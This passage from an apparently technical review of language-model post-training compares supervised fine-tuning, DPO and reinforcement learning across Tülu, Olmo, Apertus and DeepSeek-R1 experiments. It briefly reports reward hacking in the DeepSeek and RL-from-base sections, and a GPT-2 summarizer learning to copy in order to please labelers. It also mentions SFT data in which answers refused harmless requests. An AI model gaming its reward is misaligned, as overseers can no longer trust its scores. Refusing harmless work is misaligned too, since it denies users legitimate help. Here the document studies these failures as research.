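The last row supports the DPO mathematics' prediction that a feature equally common in chosen and rejected responses stays about as frequent as in the reference model. The 81.1 shows a different risk. The model learned the direction of the preference but not how far to follow it, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. A small accidental difference in a real preference set, such as slightly longer chosen responses, might likewise push a model well past anything in the data.

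All of these experiments started from chat models. A base model that rambles and rarely stops has more to gain from imitation, since even a mediocre chosen response stays on topic and ends. It seems reasonable to imitate the chosen responses once, at the start, and then use them only in the preference loss. A team can check a dataset by having a judge compare a few hundred chosen responses with the model's own answers. If the model wins about half the time, SFT on those responses will do little to improve it.

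### What the Tülu and Olmo teams put in each stage

Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 are open post-training recipes that many later experiments start from. For the 7B version of Tülu 2, the developers trained the base model Llama 2 7B on a broad SFT mix and then applied DPO. In their study of reference models, Liu and colleagues report that DPO raised this model's score on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 only from 8.50 to 9.20, while it raised Zephyr's from 7.57 to 13.42.

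Tülu 3's SFT data combines a general mix with sets aimed at precise instructions, mathematics and Python code. According to Geng and colleagues, the developers built the preference data by collecting strong models' answers to 271,000 prompts, having GPT-4o score them, and pairing the best answer with a lower-scoring one. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists checkpoints from the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages, in that order, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. None of them comes from DPO on a base model, so they show what DPO adds after SFT but are not evidence that DPO fails without it.

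Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's 8B SFT model and its prompts but replaced the preference data. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct generated all the chosen responses and the 1.5B model from the same family generated the rejected ones, with no scoring of either. The model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks, although generating the data took about 6% of the original computation and saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation. The chosen responses could not be much worse than the SFT model's own. When they met that condition, the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

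The Olmo team adopted the method for Olmo 3's reasoning model, whose preference stage is called delta learning. Delta learning is also the reason for pairing Qwen3-32B with the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B.

Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback results don't fit this neatly, because the quality of the chosen response mattered much more than the quality of the rejected one. However, Pan and colleagues reported AlpacaEval scores, while Geng and colleagues averaged over many benchmarks, including mathematics and knowledge tests. A polished style learned from the chosen responses may raise scores from chat judges but do little for mathematics. Until someone runs both designs on the same evaluations, good chosen responses are the safer choice for a chat model, and weak pairs with a clear quality gap are reasonable when strong pairs cost too much.

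### Using the same prompts twice

The direct evidence on prompt reuse is thin, and the experiences of Raghavendra, Gorbatovski and their colleagues conflict.

Current recipes don't keep the stages strictly separate. The SFT mix for LFM2, a 2025 family of small models for phones and similar devices, includes chosen responses from existing preference pairs. For the models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, these responses make up about 440,000 of the 5.39 million examples (8.2%). The stated purpose is to bring the SFT model closer to the behaviour targeted in later preference training.

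For the preference stage, they started with about a million conversations from both instruction and preference data, and sampled five new responses to each from the SFT model. A panel of language models scored these alongside the existing responses, and the best and worst became a pair. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained. Reusing a prompt should do less harm in this design, because many of the responses are new and show the SFT model's current mistakes, but this benefit has not been measured.

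The Swiss project Apertus, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, also draws on some of the same datasets in more than one training stage. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5 of its models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. The SFT mix has 3.7 million text examples, and three of its source datasets (SciRIFF, TableGPT and OpenAssistant) also supply prompts for the preference stage, although the individual prompts may differ. The overlap with reinforcement learning is clearer, because DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, contributes 101,950 SFT examples and 50,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Nearly all of those prompts therefore probably appear in the SFT data too.

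A team with plenty of prompts can use separate sets for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization with little downside. If prompts are scarce, the team can use the same ones in both stages, preferably with new responses in the second.

### Traits that preference training leaves in place

Some flaws in the SFT data will survive the preference stage. *Value Drifts* measured this for opinions, using Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. It fine-tuned them on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic instruction set. It then applied DPO, SimPO or PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF.

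At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, five times each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers defined drift magnitude as the change in a stance's average probability over a training stage. They defined drift time as the share of the stage's steps needed for that probability to come close to its highest or lowest value.

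SFT changed the models' stated opinions early in training, sometimes by a lot. Fine-tuning the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both results reflect the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

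The researchers describe the later changes from preference training on UltraFeedback as minimal, which is more accurate for DPO than for the other methods. In the three topics they tabulate, DPO changed no stance by more than 0.13, but SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected responses mostly express similar opinions and differ in style, which may be why DPO changed so little. A test of this explanation used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answers were marked as chosen, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not raise it. When the opposing answers were marked as chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because opposition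 had been rare after SFT.

*Value Drifts* attributes PPO's stability to its penalty for leaving the SFT model, and the model did drift more when β, the weight on that penalty, was smaller. For DPO, the paper says the opposite, that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference. This contradicts the objective DPO is derived from, and Liu and colleagues found that token probabilities changed more when β was smaller. The statement about DPO is probably a mistake, but it doesn't affect the main comparison, which used the same pairs and only swapped the labels.

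A team choosing demonstrations should check them for traits that its preference pairs don't contrast. The Apertus developers found several such problems in public SFT data. Some answers in a multilingual set named the wrong model as their author, so the developers had other models rewrite them under the Apertus name. Answers in another set refused harmless requests. The developers also added tool descriptions to 131,557 conversations that use no tools, because a model that sees tools only when it should call them doesn't learn when not to call them.

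SFT can also remove an ability that its data doesn't exercise. After SFT on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, the 8B Apertus model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell from 54.8 to 8.3 at 262,144 tokens. Its scores on short texts did not change. The developers added a second SFT stage with long sequences to repair this, and tested checkpoints at several lengths to choose one for the next stage.

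### How many epochs

Tunstall and colleagues trained versions of Zephyr with one to three epochs each of SFT and DPO. One epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO gave the best model. When SFT lasted longer than one epoch, additional DPO made the model worse.

With one epoch of SFT, extending DPO from one epoch to three raised MT-Bench from 7.00 to 7.34 and AlpacaEval from 86.07% to 90.60%. The AlpacaEval gain is nearly three times its standard error. The evidence that longer SFT makes longer DPO harmful is weaker because it comes from MT-Bench, which has only 160 graded answers, so the result could be due to chance.

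Tunstall and colleagues don't explain the interaction. One possible cause is the squeezing effect, the shift of probability towards outputs that are already likely. Longer SFT concentrates probability on fewer continuations, which could make this effect worse. However, stopping SFT after one epoch is not a general rule. DPO benefited from more SFT epochs in the work on software vulnerabilities, and LFM2's developers used three epochs of SFT and two of preference training.

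Longer preference training can also severely degrade a model that started well. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports runs that start from Olmo 3's 7B SFT model and use a form of DPO that compares eight responses per prompt. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks at two points in each run, presumably training steps.

| Weight of the supervised term | β | Earlier score (step) | Score at step 1,139 |
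|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 38.2 (200) | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 50.6 (500) | 46.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 50.7 (600) | 47.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 51.2 (600) | 50.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 51.1 (1,100) | 49.6 |

Without a supervised term, which trains the model to imitate good answers, the model ended up solving nothing. Adding the term prevented this collapse, and a larger β reduced the remaining decline. The two checkpoints in the last row are only 39 steps apart but differ by 1.5 points, so differences of that size may be noise. The drops of three to four points at β = 2 and β = 5 are less likely to be noise, although the developers may have picked the earlier checkpoints because they scored well, which would exaggerate the drops.

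The usual training statistics don't reliably show when to stop. Liu and colleagues trained Zephyr's and Tülu 2's SFT models with DPO for up to three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. At β = 0.1, these checkpoints scored 14.03 and 9.38 on AlpacaEval 2, against 13.42 and 9.20 for the published DPO models, so stopping at the minimum loss didn't lower the scores for these two models.

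Reward accuracy, another common statistic, is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has gained more probability than the rejected one relative to the reference. It did not reveal the failures in Liu and colleagues' experiment. When they lowered β from 0.01 to 0.005, Zephyr's reward accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.6% while its win rate fell by almost four points. Tülu 2's accuracy fell by less than a point, to 75.0%, but the model produced degenerate text. A team should therefore sample answers at every saved checkpoint and score them on the tasks it cares about.

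### Choosing the reference model

DPO starts from the SFT model and normally also uses it as the reference, so a weak SFT stage could limit DPO in both roles. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the roles by still starting from the SFT model but using one of two stronger models as the reference.

The formula shows why this could help. Suppose the SFT model's log-probability is 5 nats higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, and the stronger model's is 5 nats higher for the chosen one. With β = 0.1, the gradient weight on this pair starts at 0.50 if the SFT model is the reference and at $\sigma(0.1\times 10)$, about 0.73, if the stronger model is. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the model lags behind the reference, and the loss on the pair falls to its usual starting value only when the model has caught up.

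The gain appeared only when the two models were compatible, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. A larger model from the same family is thus the natural candidate, though the models don't need to share a tokenizer. Neither ORPO nor a version of the loss without a reference beat DPO at its best β, and neither did a version that in effect used the probability of a response without its prompt as the reference. With a poorly chosen β, DPO loses its lead over ORPO, so comparisons between methods can depend on how well each team tuned β.

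### Starting DPO after reinforcement learning

Many recipes run DPO directly after SFT and reinforcement learning last. The Apertus 1.5 developers reversed the last two stages. They trained both the 8B and 70B models with SFT, then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The 70B model then went through ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, followed by online DPO, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge picks the best and worst. The 8B model went straight from reinforcement learning to online DPO.

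For the fixed dataset, the developers kept Olmo 3's preference prompts but discarded the original responses. They had 24 models answer each prompt and used one of those models as a judge to score the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. On a scale of 1 to 5, the chosen responses average 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. The judge wrote 21.6% of the chosen responses, so the scores may partly reflect a preference for its own style.

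Xu and colleagues compared several of these paths on the 8B model, using IFEval and Multi-IF, a multilingual test of instructions over several turns.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning on IFEval, even though its judge didn't check the constraints with a program. The two stages together did better than either alone. Training on fixed pairs hardly helped, which fits Pan and colleagues' theory that fresh samples work better.

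Xu and colleagues used fixed pairs on the 70B model because of answer length. Reinforcement learning had shortened the model's average answer from 367 tokens to 253, and online DPO alone shortened it further. They compared three ways of continuing from the reinforcement learning checkpoint.

| Training after reinforcement learning | Overall average | Chat | Instruction following | Answer length, tokens | Degenerate outputs |
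|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 19.5 | 88.5 | 253 | 10.6% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 56.1 | 39.5 | 84.1 | 501 | 10.6% |
| Online DPO | 55.5 | 24.2 | 88.5 | 231 | 2.2% |
| Both kinds of pairs in each step | 55.6 | 24.4 | 88.6 | 242 | 1.1% |

DPO on fixed pairs doubled the chat score, but it also doubled the length of the answers, and judge models tend to give higher scores to longer answers. It lowered the instruction-following score by more than four points and did not reduce the rate of degenerate outputs. In the final recipe, the online stage that follows lowers that rate to 3.3%.

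The fixed-pair run used β = 25 with a version of DPO that divides each response's change in log-probability by its length. When both responses are 200 tokens long, this has the same effect as β = 0.125 in the ordinary loss, which is close to the usual 0.1.

These tests support adding a preference stage after reinforcement learning. They don't show that DPO on fixed pairs works better after reinforcement learning than directly after SFT, because the 8B runs with fixed pairs started from SFT models, while the 70B run started from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Settings transfer poorly between the two sizes. Online DPO on an earlier 70B SFT model, using the 8B model's learning rate and β, shortened answers from 280 tokens to 160 and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β avoided this.

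## Reinforcement learning directly from a base model

Reinforcement learning updates a model from the model's own samples, which is how *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from SFT. It therefore can't train the model on responses that the model would almost never write, whereas DPO on fixed pairs can. Some samples must also receive more reward than others, or training has nothing to strengthen. Either method may work on a base model when the other fails.

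### How often the base model has to succeed

GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, makes this requirement easy to see. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each response then gets an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose the group has 16 responses, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one response is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

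With a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 16 samples is $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. The table extends this to other rates and to a batch of 32 prompts, the size DeepSeek used.

| Success rate per sample | Chance of a success in 16 samples | Prompts with a success, out of 32 | Samples per prompt for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 26 | 7 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 | 69 |
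| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 | about 690 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 | about 6,900 |

At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one batch in twenty contains a success, and making up for this by sampling more takes a great deal of compute. A short SFT run that raised the rate to 1% would make useful groups about 93 times as common. Even a little SFT can therefore help a lot here, whether or not it makes the model much better on average.

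The table assumes that every prompt is equally hard. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so a model with a low average success rate can start learning from the easy ones, and this may help it succeed on the rest.

Reinforcement learning also has an advantage over DPO in teaching a model to stop. A base model's samples sometimes end after the answer and sometimes run on. Both kinds can appear in the same group, and if running on lowers the reward, the end marker gets a direct training signal. DPO lacks that contrast when both responses in each pair end properly.

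### Pass-or-fail rewards and reward models

A reward model scores every response, so 16 bad answers can still get 16 different scores. This makes a cold start less likely than with a pass-or-fail reward, but the scores help only if they reflect real differences in quality.

GRPO amplifies small scoring errors because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of two, responses that score 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1, even if the difference is noise.

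A reward model trained on an SFT model's responses may also give unreliable scores when RL starts from a base model, whose outputs can be very different from those responses. For example, a base model can repeat the question or invent user turns. A team can avoid this problem by collecting comparisons of the base model's own outputs, as some of the earliest RLHF experiments did.

### RLHF from GPT-2 to InstructGPT

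*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks. Two of them involved continuing a passage of fiction, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. For these, the team first trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. They call this supervised fine-tuning, but nobody had chosen the books as examples of either style, so it was closer to extra pretraining. After reinforcement learning with 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the starting model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one.

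For the other two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, reinforcement learning started from pretrained GPT-2 without SFT. The prompt was the text followed by "TL;DR:", a cue GPT-2 had probably seen often on the web, so the model didn't have to learn a chat template. Labelers picked the best of four summaries, and the team kept retraining the reward model on fresh samples until it had collected 60,000 labels. Summaries without a line break in the right place got a fixed score of −1, which taught the model where to end.

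The team also ran SFT alone, and SFT followed by the same reinforcement learning. In the table, ROUGE measures word overlap with human-written summaries (an average of three variants), and accuracy is the number of summaries, out of 30, that contained only claims supported by the source.

| Training | Reddit, ROUGE | Reddit, accurate | News, ROUGE | News, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 6 | 20.6 | 6 |
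| SFT | 11.9 | 8 | 31.1 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.2 | 26 | 28.7 | 29 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 12.5 | 11 | 31.6 | 20 |

Labelers preferred summaries from reinforcement learning alone to those from the two-stage model in 80% of comparisons on Reddit and 74% on news. This is weak evidence for skipping SFT, because the model trained with reinforcement learning alone had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the two-stage model. Copied sentences are usually true, and labelers who checked mainly for copying could work quickly. They even preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons, which Ziegler and colleagues take as a sign that the labelers weren't judging what the team wanted.

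Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 copied from the source text some of the time, and its copied summaries were accurate, so reinforcement learning made it copy more. After SFT on human summaries, the model mostly paraphrased, and reinforcement learning improved the paraphrases instead. SFT therefore wasn't necessary for learning in this experiment, but it changed which behaviour was available to reward.

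OpenAI's next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), started with SFT. It trained a model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then used that model as the starting point for both the policy (the model in training) and the reward model. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model about ten times larger. But the project also used larger models than the 2019 work, collected labels in batches and supervised labelers more closely, so the improvement over the earlier results can't be credited to SFT.

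InstructGPT followed the same order. Tunstall and colleagues cite it when they write that they "replicate past results" showing that models can't learn from feedback without SFT. The citation doesn't support that claim, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* has no run that applies reinforcement learning to raw GPT-3. It compares raw GPT-3, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, SFT models, and models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

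The closest experiment in that paper varied the SFT stage before reinforcement learning. OpenAI tried one and two epochs of demonstrations, mixed with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text, and found that the final ratings didn't depend much on the choice. OpenAI also tested whether a stronger penalty could prevent losses on public benchmarks, and got similar results with raw GPT-3 as the reference instead of the SFT model. Both findings suggest that the details of SFT mattered little, but neither shows what happens without it. Tunstall and colleagues ran DPO, so their experiment couldn't have replicated a reinforcement learning result anyway.

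### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

The best-known success without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the rewards came from rules rather than a learned model. One rule rewarded correct results, such as the right number in mathematics or code that passed its tests. Another, with equal weight, rewarded putting the reasoning inside the requested tags.

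The format reward helped teach the model how to lay out its answers, which is usually part of what SFT does. Even when all 16 answers to a question were wrong, those with the right tags would earn more than those without, so the model could learn the layout before it could solve the problem. This only works if the base model sometimes produces the layout, which DeepSeek's plain-text prompt described.

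Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The base model could therefore already solve some of these problems before training. If every question had a success rate of 15.6%, 93% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one correct answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million in total.

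The reference model also constrained R1-Zero less than it constrains a model trained with DPO. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from DeepSeek-V3-Base but did not permanently keep it close.

DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data when pretraining R1-Zero's base model, but it found many answers by OpenAI models in the web pages it used. It also says the corpus exposed the model to a significant amount of reasoning. R1-Zero is still stronger evidence than similar runs on Qwen2.5, whose pretraining deliberately included question-answer pairs, but it doesn't test a model that had never seen an assistant's answers.

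R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its rewards didn't cover. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek collected thousands of prompts, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, then DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more of it using these examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on this "cold-start" data before starting reinforcement learning again.

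The name "cold-start data" is a little misleading, since R1-Zero had already shown that reinforcement learning could start from the base model without such data. DeepSeek describes its motivation for using the data as mainly about the product. The data alone didn't stop the model from mixing languages, so in the next stage DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

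| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on cold-start data | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
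| R1 | Reinforcement learning with rules and reward models | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold-start SFT raised instruction following by 25 points over R1-Zero and doubled the AlpacaEval score. In mathematics, the final R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but nine points lower on CNMO, a Chinese competition. DeepSeek argues that SFT can restrict exploration because human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that help a model. The CNMO result fits that argument, but R1 also had the language reward and much more general training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

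For a team choosing a pipeline, the source of the demonstrations may matter more than the scores. The first SFT set came largely from a model trained without SFT, so reinforcement learning can supply demonstrations for a later supervised stage.

### Runs on smaller and more open base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that training like R1-Zero's significantly improved the accuracy of a diverse range of open base models, so R1-Zero's success doesn't depend on its 671 billion parameters. It also finds that starting from conventional SFT may limit the advanced reasoning behaviours that appear later, in line with DeepSeek's argument.

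However, *Olmo 3* warns that better reasoning may not be the main reason scores rise after such a run. If the training corpus contained the test questions, a reward unrelated to correctness can raise the score as much as a reward for correct answers. And if the original prompt was poorly suited to the base model, adapting to the prompt can account for more of the gain than better reasoning does.

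The Olmo team responded with an open set-up called Olmo 3 RL-Zero. The team first removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning data and the earlier training text. It then trained the Olmo 3 base model separately on mathematics, code, following precise instructions and general chat, and once on a mixture of all four. "Zero" means there was no separate SFT stage, but the base model had already seen over a million instruction examples in mid-training, so these runs don't show what reinforcement learning can do without any demonstrations.

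Outsiders can't check most other corpora this way. A simple safeguard is a control run with random rewards. If its score rises about as much as the main run's, the reward isn't responsible for the gain.

### Where a supervised warm-up still helped

Other experiments found SFT necessary, mostly for the format of the output. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and on visual navigation. Reinforcement learning transferred better to changed rules and unfamiliar images, while SFT tended to memorize the training rules. But the reinforcement learning runs started from an SFT model, and the paper concludes that they needed SFT to stabilize the output format. An answer that a program can't parse gets no reward, even if the reasoning is right.

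*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that RL training hardly converged without SFT, because the base model followed the task so poorly that nearly all its responses got low scores. In one run the reward rose while the success rate stayed low. This can happen with any reward that a model can increase without solving the task, including one for format. The same problem appeared when training started from an early SFT checkpoint, so a very short warm-up isn't always enough.

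These failures are consistent with R1-Zero's success. DeepSeek's base model could already solve some competition problems and follow a layout described in plain text. A weaker model asked to use an unfamiliar output format may have a success rate close to the one in the bottom row of the sampling table.

Agents that use tools are a good example, since a base model is unlikely to guess the exact syntax of a tool it has never seen. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose outputs were too malformed to grade before an SFT warm-up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) likewise uses a light warm-up to teach the action format for a medication-refill task, but the SFT model did so well that reinforcement learning had little left to improve.

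SFT can also create a cold start. For a diagnostic task, the clinical team deliberately removed many high-risk cases from the demonstrations. The resulting model did well on average but might rarely sample the right behaviour in those cases, so reinforcement learning would have little to reward. A team should therefore separately measure how often the model samples the right behaviour on rare but important prompts.

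*Vela* (October 2026) applied the same reinforcement learning settings to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and to a version first trained with SFT on 18,800 examples derived from user behaviour. On both benchmarks, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone finished below the SFT model's starting score, and reinforcement learning then improved the SFT model further. However, the SFT model had seen far more data, since one reinforcement learning run used 2,000 tasks and the other 2,330 examples. *Vela* calls the starting model a base model, but its name lacks Qwen's "Base" label, so the comparison is weak evidence about starting from pretraining alone.

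The protein-function experiment is fairer because it kept the total number of examples fixed. In that experiment, reinforcement learning alone did far better than SFT alone but worse than a mix of the two, so SFT was useful but not necessary for learning.

The kind of SFT also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026) compares several versions on Qwen3-8B-Base, each followed by identical reinforcement learning. Standard SFT produced a weaker model than DFT, which reweights the SFT loss, but that model then improved a lot, while the DFT model improved less, especially in Pass@16, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. PriFT uses the pretrained model's own predictions to guide SFT, and its best version averaged 47.65% after reinforcement learning, 4.98 points above the strongest alternative. The best-scoring SFT checkpoint is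 not always the best place to start. Pass@16 is a useful second measure, because reinforcement learning has little to work with when a model confidently gives the same wrong answer 16 times. The comparison has no run that skips SFT, so it can't show whether any of these versions is a better starting point than the base model itself.

### How far the results carry over to preferences

Most of the recent evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. It includes R1-Zero, the card game, and Olmo 3's runs on mathematics, code and precise instructions. These results show that a base model can learn from its own samples, but they don't show that a learned reward model can guide it to good open-ended answers.

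Ziegler and colleagues tested preference learning without SFT by training summarizers with rewards based on human preferences. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) is a more recent test, in which models write a long chain of reasoning before a chat answer and a reward model scores the result. The paper reports that this method can produce strongly aligned models when applied directly to base models, and credits part of the benefit to a strong reward model. These two results refute the general claim that models can't learn from preferences without SFT, but they don't show that skipping SFT is better for a chat model.

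A model trained on preference rewards also has less time to recover from a poor start. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training risked reward hacking, where the model raises its score without giving better answers. R1-Zero had 10,400 steps with rule-based rewards. A base model that needs thousands of steps to learn to converse may start exploiting a reward model first. If so, SFT is more valuable before preference-based reinforcement learning than R1-Zero's results suggest, unless the team can first teach the conversational format with rule-based rewards.

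The results carry over even less to DPO. R1-Zero's training used fresh samples, an explicit reward for format and a regularly replaced reference model, and ordinary DPO on fixed pairs has none of these. Online DPO is closer, because the judge can reject the model's own responses when they go on too long. The Apertus developers got good results with it, but only from models that had already been through SFT.
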